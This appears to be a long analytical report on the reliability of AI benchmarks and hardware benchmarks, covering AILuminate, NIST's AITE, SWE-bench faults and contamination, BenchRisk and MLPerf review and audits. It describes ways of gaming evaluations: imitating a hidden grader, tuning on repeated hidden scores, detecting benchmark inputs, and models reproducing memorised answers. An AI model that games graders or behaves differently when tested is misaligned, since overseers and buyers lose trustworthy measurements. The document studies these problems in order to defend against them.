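In the table, the online practice test has 12,000 prompts under the same licence as the offline one, so "50%" probably means the practice half of all 24,000 prompts. That would be more reassuring, because the practice and official sets would be separate. The online practice test would also be as long as the official one. MLCommons does not say this explicitly. It also describes the demo test as a 10% sample of the official test in one place and of the practice test in another. The first description is probably a mistake, since it would mean that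 MLCommons had publicly released 1,200 confidential prompts. A vendor that lost a contract over its grade could reasonably ask MLCommons to clarify both points in writing.

Even if the prompts are separate, the online practice test may reveal how the private grader makes decisions. MLCommons lets developers see how the grader classified individual prompts in its practice tests. If this includes the online test, one run would give a developer 12,000 examples of the grader's decisions. The developer could use them to train an imitation of the grader and put it in front of its chatbot as a filter.

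### NIST's closed test environment

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of hidden tests. NIST (2026) invites data providers to supply a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it. In return, they learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so the questions, unlike AILuminate's, should not have to pass through a vendor's servers.

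According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. A company must still be willing to hand over its model, even if that secret model is its main asset. The data provider has its own copy of the data and must take care not to train a model on it.

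NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, all of which use images:

- In the quantum test, a model looks at 641 image patches of measurements from quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons, and judges whether each shows one dot, two or none.
- The genome test has 10,000 trials in which a model helps to curate genetic variants, using pictures of small regions of the human genome.
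- In the public-safety test, a model has to recognise events in 3,000 trials.

NIST plans four phases, without fixed dates. It will accept a very limited number of new tests and models in the first phase, a small number in the second and a large number in the third. The fourth is for long-term growth, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. It promises to publish the result of every submitted system with the submitter's name and a measure of uncertainty, so a company can't test many versions in private and reveal only the best, as some did on LMArena.

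NIST scheduled testing to begin in August 2026. In the middle of that month, its *AITE Test Results* page still showed the trial entry the programme had started with, an open-source model called "Example Model 1". On the quantum test, the model gives a probability for each of the three possible states. Its mean squared error, which measures how far these probabilities are from the experts' labels, was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.30).

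The interval shows how precise the number is, but a reader also needs to know how NIST calculates the number. Suppose the experts assign each image to exactly one state. A program that ignored the images and gave every state a probability of one third would have an error of 0.22 if NIST averages the errors for the three states, and 0.67 if it adds them. The example model would do worse than this program in the first case and much better in the second.

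NIST has more experience with hidden tests of face recognition. Truong and colleagues describe how, in 2006, it tested all vendors on the same private images. NIST often keeps its test data secret even after a round ends, so that the data remain useful. It publishes detailed reports on errors such as false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, and has studied whether error rates differ between demographic groups. Any vendor can take part, and government buyers use the results widely.

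AITE has the same neutral operator and the same secrecy, but its scores will be harder to interpret than false match rates, which have an agreed meaning and are useful to both border agencies and phone makers. A model's score on quantum dots is of little use to a buyer who wants the model for something else. NIST warns that results on its few current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. It also says that the results are not an endorsement, so a vendor that advertised its AITE score as government approval would be misrepresenting it.

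### How repeated submissions leak information

Scores can reveal answers to a secret test. Suppose a contest asks ten yes-or-no questions and reports only the total score. An entrant answers "yes" to everything and scores 6, then changes the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 7, the correct answer is "no", and if it falls to 5, the correct answer is "yes". After testing nine questions this way, the entrant knows nine answers and can work out the tenth from the original total.

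When the questions are secret too, the developer can still use the score to decide which changes to keep, though it can't change one answer at a time. Suppose a chatbot answers 300 of 500 hidden questions correctly. Its developer makes a small change that doesn't improve the chatbot but alters 20 answers, each as likely to become right as wrong. The developer keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. On average, each attempt adds about 1.8 correct answers. After ten attempts that affect different questions, the chatbot is no better than before, but its score has risen from 60% to about 63.5%.

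This differs from testing 27 finished variants and publishing the best, because the gains accumulate. It can also happen without any intention to cheat, since engineers normally keep whatever raises the score. Some regulators restrict the reuse of test data for this reason.

Operators usually limit both the number of attempts and the amount of feedback. They may allow only a few official runs, or report a grade instead of an exact score. In the example, rounding the score to the nearest five points would hide most of the changes, because a typical change moves the score by less than a point. AILuminate's five grades have a similar effect, although a developer whose system is close to a grade boundary can still learn from a small change.

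An operator can use separate questions for feedback and for the final result. The competition site Kaggle shows entrants a public score while they work but ranks them on a hidden set, so leaks from the public score do little harm to the final ranking. An operator could also draw new questions for every attempt, and Truong and colleagues cite theoretical work in economics and computer science that favours such randomness. Random draws make the score less useful for tuning, but they also make comparisons between vendors less precise, and a vendor with a poor result could blame the draw.

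Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* allowed much more feedback. From September to the end of November 2026, entrants submitted programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly, and received a score for every submission. The organisers let each person join only one team, which makes it harder to gain attempts through extra accounts. They planned a final scoring run after the deadline and a manual review of the top entries. The ten best teams must publish their code, which lets anyone who suspects that a winner tuned its program to the hidden data run it on other data.

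### Private content and public design

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the test for wrong answers or bias. Even simple facts about AILuminate are hard to establish, such as whether language models helped write its prompts. MLCommons describes the prompts as "human-created", whereas *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* lists AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce data. Both may be partly right. The answer matters because a model may do better or worse on prompts it helped write, but nobody outside MLCommons can examine the official ones.

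Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. By content they mean the questions, the answers and the rules for turning answers into a score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with the evidence that it does so. They compare five cases:

| Case | Content | Design | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admission test | Secret | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades | People forget the questions, but a company can store everything sent to its model |
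| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret | Published protocols | Limited detail about the tasks |
| SEAL, run by the company Scale AI | Secret | Only partly public | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena, now LMArena | New prompts from users | Mostly public | Developers can optimise for a known ranking method |
| HELM, run by Stanford | Mostly public | Public | Models may train on the questions |

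The proposal is sensible for the questions themselves, and AILuminate already follows much of it. MLCommons publishes the benchmark's hazard definitions and a technical paper but keeps the official prompts secret.

Secrecy works less well for scoring rules. Truong and colleagues want to hide scoring thresholds so that developers can't aim at them, but also say operators should disclose their scoring methods. Disclosure is better when a result is used in a contract, because a losing bidder will want to know why 12 violations earned one grade and 11 another, and an agency could hardly defend a decision based on a secret threshold. MLCommons publishes its thresholds. This gives developers a target, but they can reach it on unseen prompts only by reducing the number of responses that the grader marks as violations.

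The SAT also shows how much a secret test depends on inspection by people who can see it. Specialists monitor how candidates perform on each question and whether the questions are fair to different groups. Public design can't replace this work, because a benchmark with an excellent published definition of safety may still contain hundreds of badly written prompts. Truong and colleagues mention third-party audits, but their proposal probably needs them more than they acknowledge.

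### How common faulty items are

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to look for mistakes in 168 benchmarks. One agent downloads a benchmark and puts the material for each task into a common format. Another examines the instructions, software environment and grading, then reports each problem with evidence and a suggested correction. It classifies problems as major if they make the task unsolvable and minor if an expert could work around them.

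The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety (42.2%), followed by medicine (41.5%). About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned grading, which many of those benchmarks leave to language models.

The agents make mistakes too. People checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% if partly correct findings count. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 73% figure runs from about 60% to 83%, and the rate can't be checked for any one field. The agents also miss faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently identified 21 faults in their tasks, and the automated audit found 14 of them fully and another three partly. The overall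 figure of 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

The agents found more problems when they could also read records of models attempting the tasks. With these records, people fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores on that benchmark by 9.9% and changed how some models ranked. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores could have picked the wrong one because of those tasks.

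An operator of a hidden test could use the same method, but would have to show the secret items to the auditing model. If MLCommons used Claude through Anthropic's service, it would send the official prompts to a company whose chatbots it grades. It could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. An operator that let a model choose which items to delete should also check that the deletions don't favour that model.

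### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experienced engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many tests were faulty and models had seen the answers.

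OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing difficult ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the instructions, so a program that solves the problem with a different name fails. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though there may be more faulty tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

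To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct code change, with its line numbers, from little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, but OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

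The two defects make each other worse. A model can't deduce a function name that the task doesn't state, but it may have memorized the name from the original code, so a faulty task becomes a test of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the 82 faulty tasks were unsolvable without memorized details, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

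OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two.

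The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions. In other cases, models may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out. Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them, so a buyer can't correct for them by adding a few points to every model's score.

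### BenchRisk, a score for benchmarks

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* introduces a method called BenchRisk for judging how well a benchmark's operator has guarded against such problems. It lists 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead a user and 196 precautions. Each possible failure has a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and falls with each precaution the operator takes. The risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and the benchmark earns points for how much its precautions reduce that risk.

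For example, the failure "developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times" has a severity of 0.8, so the risk starts at 0.8. MLCommons restricts official AILuminate tests, and the reviewers estimated that this restriction would reduce the likelihood of the failure by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public benchmark that anyone can run without limit, earns none.

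BenchRisk adds up a benchmark's points in each of five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100. Longevity, meaning how long a benchmark stays reliable, was the weakest area for most of the 26 benchmarks. The private version of the first ARC-AGI benchmark scored 52 for longevity, while the public version scored 9. Both versions scored 44 for comprehensiveness, since keeping questions secret doesn't broaden what a test covers.

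AILuminate had the highest average, 74, and some of BenchRisk's developers also worked on it. This overlap does not show that they favoured it, and the trial version of AILuminate, which also shared a developer with BenchRisk, averaged only 41. But the severities and reductions are expert estimates, and applying them is partly subjective. When five reviewers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions.

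The BenchRisk team also plans to accept operators' own statements about their precautions without asking for evidence. A buyer can use BenchRisk as a list of questions for an operator but should ask for proof of the answers. BenchRisk scores don't measure how many items are faulty, so a well-protected benchmark could score well and still have many errors.

### Who corrects and retires a benchmark

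MLCommons decides when to replace AILuminate's prompts and when to retire a version. Anyone can report a problem by email, and a developer can question an official score or ask about a large gap between its practice and official grades. MLCommons then investigates its own test.

There may be no one with the authority to make every user of a public benchmark accept a correction. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 found problems in 22 tasks and proposed fixes. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked all of SWE-bench Pro, judged 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable and told the maintainers, but got no reply.

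Users of a benchmark may then make their own corrections. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems. A model that solves 387 of those scores 80.0%, but on all 500 it could score anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solves. Buyers comparing scores from different sources need to check that the scores come from the same set of tasks.

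Benchmarks can be retired just as informally. OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores did not oblige anyone else to stop. A developer that drops a benchmark also avoids being compared on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, which explains how the firm calculates its widely used index of model performance, lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and other well-known tests as "legacy". An index operator can thus make a benchmark much less prominent without controlling it.

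These changes can happen before a large purchase is complete. A buyer who followed OpenAI's advice in March 2026 and required SWE-bench Pro scores in a tender would have found that advice withdrawn by July. The buyer could protect itself by naming the exact benchmark version in the tender and reserving the right to replace it. If the operator corrects faulty items before the buyer awards the contract, it should rescore every bidder's stored answers, including those of bidders who did not complain.

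Once an operator retires a hidden test for good, it has less reason to keep the questions secret. MLCommons could publish old official prompts that do not overlap with current ones, leaving out any dangerous in themselves. Outsiders could then check the test behind earlier grades for faults and bias. Their findings would come too late for most contracts based on those grades, but they would show buyers how carefully MLCommons prepares the prompts that are still secret.

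## Reviewing and auditing submitted results

MLPerf's speed results are reviewed more openly than AILuminate's grades. Submitters hand over their code, and competitors spend several weeks looking for rule violations before the scores become public.

MLPerf's submission rules from around version 4.0, in 2024, describe this procedure in detail. MLCommons revises the rules between rounds and has since added new compliance tests, which are extra runs that check whether a submission broke a run rule. The inference benchmark reached version 6.1 in September 2026 (Schilling, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). Anyone disputing a result will therefore need the rules for the round it belongs to.

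### From the deadline to publication

A server maker must register at least eight weeks before submitting a result to the MLPerf benchmark. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow only members and test partners to submit results for review. The checklist in MLCommons' *Submission Rules* also requires error-correcting memory for closed datacentre entries.

During the two weeks before the deadline, the company can upload encrypted results so that rivals can't see them. A program checks the files and displays the scores or any errors. The company must then confirm the results as final, or MLPerf will disregard them. The program can detect a missing log or an accuracy below the minimum, but it can't determine whether the code behind a valid log broke a rule, and submissions that pass must still go through review.

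MLPerf's submission deadline is 1 p.m. Pacific Time on a Friday, but it accepts submissions for another hour, a grace period it intends to advertise "as little as possible". In the sample schedule, submitters receive a summary of the results at 1.30 p.m., half an hour before the grace period ends. Latecomers could then see their rivals' scores before submitting, so the chair presumably waits for late submissions before sending the summary.

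| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Submission on Friday |
| 1 | Submitters read each other's code and file objections by Friday |
| 2 | Companies respond on Monday, and the review committee rules on objections on Tuesday and Thursday |
| 3 | Companies fix their code, with final scores on Tuesday and a last chance to withdraw on Wednesday |
| 4 | Press briefings start on Monday, and MLPerf publishes results and code on Wednesday |

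Every MLPerf submitter must review at least one other submitter's work. MLPerf ranks submitters by number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so the two largest submitters review each other. All submitters can see all the code and may also review submissions they were not assigned.

Suppose a rival finds that the server maker's code merges identical queries, which MLPerf forbids in the closed division. The rival must file an objection that cites the offending lines of code, the section of the rules they violate and, where relevant, the lines of MLPerf's reference version that they should match. It can't object only because 100,000 tokens per second seems too high. Other companies can add their names to the objection, and any company can remove its own. If no names are left at the filing deadline, the objection lapses.

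The server maker may admit the problem and start on a fix, or dispute it. The review committee consists of the submitters, the chairs of the working groups, and MLCommons' executive director and board president. It tries to reach "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitters vote openly, with one vote per organisation. Members who haven't submitted results may vote only to break a tie, and if no eligible chair is able and willing to break it, a random number generator decides.

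If the committee upholds the objection, it gives the company basic guidance on an acceptable fix. The company corrects the code, and the rival checks the correction and removes its name from the objection. If the two can't agree, the committee decides at its final review meeting. If it accepts the fix and the machine produces 96,000 tokens per second with the corrected code, MLPerf publishes that figure, and buyers will probably never learn about the dispute.

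The company can also withdraw some or all of its results until Wednesday of the third week, when it has known its rivals' scores for almost three weeks. A vendor whose machine turns out slower than expected can therefore drop out of the comparison, so the published tables a buyer sees may not include every machine MLPerf received results for.

### What the compliance tests would catch

Reviewers may miss rule violations when they read code, so MLPerf also requires compliance tests in the closed and network divisions. MLCommons describes them as a basic check on some of the rules. A failed test shows an anomaly but not its cause, and the submitter must then explain it adequately to the committee. Reddi and colleagues described the ideas behind the three oldest tests in their 2019 paper on the inference benchmark. The later tests deal with language models.

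| Test | How it works | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| TEST01 | Logs some answers during a speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run | A system that gives worse answers when only speed counts |
| TEST04 | Compares speed on repeated queries with speed on different ones | Stored answers, which make repeated queries much faster |
| TEST05 | Repeats the speed run with other random seeds | Tuning to the official sequence of queries |
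| TEST06 | Compares a language model's output with the number of tokens reported | Inflated token counts, for example from padding after the answer has ended |
| TEST07 | Grades answers to GPQA science questions during a speed run | A faster but less accurate configuration used only for speed |
| TEST09 | Compares the average length of the output with that of the reference version | Answers that are cut short or padded |

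The 2024 rules required TEST01, TEST04 and TEST05 for the image-classification model ResNet-50, but only TEST06 for Llama 2 70B and no tests for two other generative models. The server maker would not have had to run the caching test on Llama 2 70B, so its rival would have had to find the merged queries by reading the code.

MLCommons introduced TEST07 and TEST09 in version 6.0, together with a benchmark based on the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Its earlier inference benchmarks used one dataset for both speed and accuracy. In the GPT-OSS benchmark, the model summarises medical articles at low reasoning effort in the speed run and works on hard mathematics, science and programming problems at high effort in the accuracy run. Without a further check, a submitter could pass the accuracy run with one configuration and use a faster, less accurate one for the ungraded summaries.

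TEST07 makes this harder by running questions with known answers in the speed configuration. It uses only one of the three accuracy datasets because using all three would take too much compute.

TEST09 requires the mean output length to be within 10% of the reference version's mean. For a reference mean of 1,250 tokens, the permitted range would be 1,125 to 1,375. Length matters because MLPerf measures speed in tokens per second. The machine must process about 5,000 tokens of article text before writing, and a longer summary spreads that work over more output tokens, which can raise the measured speed. A summary that breaks off early lets the machine finish the request sooner.

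Neither test measures the quality of the summaries. A system that answered the science questions well but wrote poor summaries of the right average length would pass both. To do this deliberately, the submitter would have to make the system distinguish the two kinds of input. MLPerf's ban on benchmark detection forbids that, but reviewers and auditors would still have to notice it.

Submitters run the compliance tests on their own machines and upload the logs, so a company willing to falsify its speed logs could falsify the compliance logs too.

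### How an audit works

MLPerf introduced random third-party audits with version 0.7 of its inference benchmark, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *MLPerf Inference v0.7 Results* (2020). In that round, 23 organisations submitted more than 1,200 results. If MLPerf picked one of 23 submitters at random in each round, a company that submitted every time would have about a 4% chance of an audit per round and a 36% chance over ten rounds, or five years at two rounds a year.

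Under the *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), only systems in the "available" category qualify for an audit. After a system is selected, the auditor and the company sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company gives the auditor remote access to the machine. If direct access is impossible, the company shares its screen and types the commands the auditor asks for. The audit takes at least four hours and can last several days.

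The auditor first checks that the machine's hardware, operating system, drivers and other software match the description the company submitted. The company must use the code it submitted, and the auditor should ask it to download a new copy. If the auditor finds a discrepancy or an important change that the company didn't report, the company must give the auditor and MLCommons a written explanation. The company must also show evidence that customers can buy the system.

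The auditor then chooses benchmarks to rerun, or draws them at random. By convention, the new results should be within 2% of the submitted ones. For the server maker's 96,000 tokens per second, the rerun should reach at least 94,080. The rerun must also meet the accuracy target, and the auditor can ask the company to repeat the compliance tests. If the company submitted power measurements, the auditor checks that the power log covers the same period as the workload, because otherwise the company could have measured the power while the machine was idle.

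Remote access also lets outsiders check systems too large for them to assemble, such as those in AMD's version 6.1 entries. Schilling reported that these used up to 512 chips.

While the benchmarks run, the auditor inspects the code and asks how the system prepares its inputs, which number formats it uses and how the company optimised the model. Jiang also suggests checking for stored answers by having the company damage the model slightly, for example by removing a ReLU layer (which turns negative numbers into zeros). The damaged model still does almost the same amount of arithmetic, so its speed should hardly change, but its accuracy should collapse. If the answers remain good, they can't have come from the damaged model, and the system probably stored them from earlier runs.

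This check would miss what the server maker's code did, which was to calculate the answer to each distinct query once and reuse it for the duplicates. With a damaged model, the code would calculate a bad answer once and reuse that. Accuracy would collapse and speed would stay the same, just as in a system that calculated every answer separately. TEST04 is better suited to this case because it compares repeated queries with different ones.

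The auditor can also ask for evidence that the optimisations work on models outside the benchmark. For the language model BERT, the company might change the vocabulary size or the number of layers and show that the software still runs the model fast. Jiang would also allow a company to point to developer blogs about other models. These are weaker evidence because the vendor may have written them, but the auditor decides what is sufficient.

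Such evidence can reveal what a code review misses. Under the 2024 rules, an available system may depend on ready-made software that the submitter identifies only by name and version. Rivals can read the submitter's own code but not necessarily that software's source code. They could easily miss an optimisation like the one in Intel's compiler, but running a different model might expose it.

### The 2% and 5% thresholds

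During review, the committee may waive a fault if fixing it would change performance by less than 2% and would not affect the order of the competitors. The submitter is expected to correct it in future submissions. The 2% limit applies to the total effect, so a company can't have three faults of 1% each waived separately. If the server maker reports 96,000 tokens per second and a rival reports 95,500, even a single 1% fault can't be waived, because correcting it would reduce the server maker's figure to 95,040 and put it behind the rival.

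The threshold is higher after publication. MLPerf treats a published result as non-compliant if the submission broke the rules and the fix would reduce performance by more than 5%. Suppose reviewers missed another fault in the server maker's code, and fixing it would reduce performance by 3%. They could have insisted on a correction before publication, but afterwards the fault would be too small to make the result non-compliant, and the table would continue to show 96,000 instead of the correct 93,120.

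The higher threshold has a practical case behind it, since customers and advertisers may already be using the published figures. But it also benefits a submitter whose moderate fault goes undetected for a month. A buyer comparing two machines whose scores differ by less than 5% should not treat their ranking as settled.

Any MLCommons member can object to a published result by email. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they don't reject it, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the submitter's response. The rules don't give buyers outside MLCommons the right to object, so they would have to persuade a member to do it for them. They can, however, see which results MLCommons has modified or invalidated in the change log on its *Benchmark Suite Results* page.

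### Competitors as judges

MLPerf has competitors review all submissions and audits only some of them. The TPC relies more on its certified auditors, who must approve every result. Its 2010 rules for TPC-C allow auditors to earn a fee for the audit but not to benefit financially from the outcome.

Competitors are well qualified to review each other's results. Their engineers have spent months making the same models run fast, so they know which speeds are plausible and where a shortcut might be. They also have a reason to look closely, because they may lose sales if a rival's violation goes undetected. A professional auditor who knows the rules well may still fail to notice that a result is too good for the hardware.

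MLPerf may audit so selectively partly because it is hard to find people who understand the latest accelerators but don't work for a company that sells them. Time alone probably doesn't explain it, since auditing all 23 submitters in the 2020 round for the minimum of four hours each would have taken only 92 hours.

Committee members vote on cases involving their own submissions, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. MLPerf says the committee operates on "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest", and calls this a practical response to the presence of competitors. The argument has some merit, because if only the accused company abstained, its rivals would decide the case, and if everyone with a stake abstained, hardly anyone would be left to vote.

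But the interests aren't always balanced. A parent company and its subsidiaries share one vote, whereas commercial partners each have their own. In version 6.0, nine companies besides AMD entered AMD-based machines. If a rival objected to software that all ten used, ten voters would have something to lose. Some of these companies also sell machines with NVIDIA chips, so they would not necessarily vote together. Submitters may also agree with each other but not with buyers, for example on whether to interpret a rule generously when this makes every machine look faster.

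Submitters also help write the tests. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, MLCommons thanked engineers from NVIDIA and Krai for a new text-to-video benchmark, and engineers from Dell and AMD for another new benchmark. Zhihan Jiang, who wrote the audit guidelines, is also credited as an author on a 2026 NVIDIA post about its MLPerf results. This doesn't show that anyone bent a rule, and few people outside these companies could do the work.

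The secrecy is harder to defend. The committee's discussions, votes and decisions are confidential, so a customer would not be entitled to see the reasons for a decision. MLCommons also deletes the private submission files when the next round becomes public or is discontinued. Decisions don't create precedents, so the committee could treat the same technique differently in two rounds unless it had changed the written rules in between. A two-thirds majority can also depart from the rules or exclude a submission, for instance if it judges the entry deceptive or "not of interest to the community".

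Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a company that withdraws a result may not want the public to see its code or score. MLPerf releases the code for published results, so anyone can inspect it. It could also publish anonymised summaries of its rulings. The rules already allow members to share the general nature of a decision, because the decision may show that a rule needs changing.

### Models behind an API

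An auditor needs access to the machine, but many customers can use a model only through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts and receive answers. They can time the responses, grade them and measure their length, but they can't identify the chips, compare the software with a declaration, inspect the code or damage the model to look for stored answers. It is hard to verify even that the provider is running the advertised model.

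Reruns are also less informative. Other customers' requests can slow a shared service, so an honest provider might miss a 2% tolerance at a busy time. Repeated prompts may run faster for a legitimate reason. Many requests to an AI agent begin with the same instructions, and a provider can reuse its processing of those instructions without storing any answers. NVIDIA (2026) lists this technique, called prefix caching, among the optimisations in its entries.

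When a model's weights are public, an outsider can run a copy and compare it with a hosted service offering the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tests 103 such services, covering six open models, on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. Using 95% confidence intervals, 24 services had statistically significantly lower scores than the firm's own copy. If all the services were as accurate as the copy, chance alone would produce only two or three such results.

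The comparison doesn't show whether compression, a bug or something else caused a lower score. The margin of error on the combined score averages 4.3 points either way, so the comparison will miss many smaller losses. Outsiders also can't use the method on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because they have no copy to run.

MLCommons (2026) introduced MLPerf Endpoints to measure services as customers use them. The test program sends requests to a web address, which may belong to a managed cloud service or a machine on a vendor's premises. AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and NVIDIA took part in the first demonstration on 19 March 2026, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* page. Submitters can enter results at any time instead of waiting for the next round, but MLCommons has promised to keep peer review and audits.

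Some of the checking is automatic. Under MLCommons's June 2026 instructions, each submission needs 7 to 32 measurements at different numbers of simultaneous requests. These must cover four ranges, from fast responses for a few users to high total output for many, so a vendor can't show only the load that suits its machine. The checking program recalculates the speeds and rejects results below the accuracy target. It also confirms that completed and failed requests add up to the number sent, which would expose a submitter that left out failed requests.

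MLCommons plots the results as steps instead of joining the measured points with a smooth curve. Performance can change abruptly as load increases, so a curve might show speeds that the system never reached.

None of these checks can show what is running behind the address. MLCommons therefore asks submitters to describe their hardware and software, and to provide source code if they enter the "Standardized" division. This can work when the submitter is the provider and is willing to let an auditor in. A customer who measures somebody else's service can't provide its source code or give an auditor access to the machines. The customer's result may be good evidence of the speed and quality they received, but not of how the provider achieved them.

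Version 1.0 also checks quality during speed runs with AI agents by comparing the model's tool calls and its reading of the user's intent with reference values. A separate run on SWE-bench Verified tests whether the model can still complete whole programming tasks. The faults OpenAI found in that benchmark matter less here, because the run checks whether faster serving has made the same model worse.

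Rolling submissions now allow results to appear before review is complete. On 16 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system delivered over ten times as many tokens per second per kilowatt as its older GB300 NVL72. The comparison used the Kimi K3 model and required at least 50 tokens per second per user. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but a footnote described the Vera Rubin result as provisional pending peer review.

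The footnote lists 41,414 tokens per second at 100.89 kilowatts for Vera Rubin and 2,210 at 60 kilowatts for GB300, or about 410 and 37 tokens per second per kilowatt, a ratio of about 11.1. Reviewers would have to find a fault that accounted for more than 10% of Vera Rubin's measured performance to bring the ratio below ten. The choice of measured points may also favor Vera Rubin slightly. GB300 gave each user 56.2 tokens per second, compared with Vera Rubin's 50.4, so it could perhaps have served a few more users before its speed per user fell to the limit of 50.

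## Outside assessors and their independence

An MLPerf audit can confirm that a particular machine reached its published speed. A chatbot buyer may also want to know whether the vendor tests its models properly, and whether anyone without a stake in the sale agrees that it does. These questions require different kinds of assessors, which a vendor's sales material may not distinguish.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

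Suppose a company sells a chatbot to hospitals. A testing laboratory sends prompts to a fixed version of the chatbot and reports how many answers were acceptable. An auditor examines the company against stated criteria, for example by checking its records to see whether it followed its own release procedure. A certification body decides whether a product or organisation meets a standard and, if so, issues a certificate, usually for a limited period and with later checks.

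Buyers can easily read too much into a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. A certified company could still sell a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses, because the certification body does not grade the chatbot's answers.

A good test result can mislead when it is taken as evidence about the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. An assessor may test the main product while a version made for one customer has weaker safeguards. A model that behaves well in a chat window may do harm once it runs as an agent with tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that developers use models internally long before release, so a test of the finished model comes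 too late for some of the most serious risks.

### What accreditation of a laboratory covers

A laboratory can ask an accreditation body to assess it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The assessors look at four main things:

- **Competence.** The staff must know how to do the tests, and the laboratory must keep evidence of their training and supervision.
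- **Valid methods.** The laboratory must show that it can carry out a published method correctly, or validate a method of its own. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results.
- **Traceable records.** Someone else should be able to repeat a test from the records under nearly the same conditions. Physical measurements must also link back to reference standards through a chain of calibrations.
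- **Impartiality.** The laboratory must identify commercial and other pressures on its judgement and control them.

Assessors of AI systems can keep good records, but they have no reference unit of harmfulness for calibrating a grader. The nearest substitute is probably a set of answers that qualified people have already graded.

An accredited laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must document how it allows for uncertainty. For AILuminate's top grade, the laboratory would need a rule for chatbots that score just under the limit.

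Accreditation applies only to the tests listed in the laboratory's scope, so a laboratory accredited only for electrical safety testing is not accredited to test chatbots. Accreditation does not mean that the products tested are approved, that a benchmark measures what a particular buyer cares about, or that the laboratory is independent of the vendor. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if it controls the pressures on its staff. A buyer should therefore ask for the accreditation's scope and find out who owns the laboratory.

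### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

One purpose of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is to give laboratories shared methods, which make their results easier to compare. Part 2, published in 2025, gives an overview of testing AI systems and applies existing software-testing standards to them. It is a technical specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard.

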